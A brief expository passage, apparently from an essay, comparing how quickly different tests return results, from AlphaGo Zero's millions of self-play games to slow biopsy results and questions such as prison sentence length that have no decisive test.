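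Tests also differ in speed. AlphaGo Zero received the results of 4.9 million games in three days, while a hospital may wait a week for a single biopsy result. Some questions, such as how long a burglar should spend in prison, have no test that gives a decisive result.
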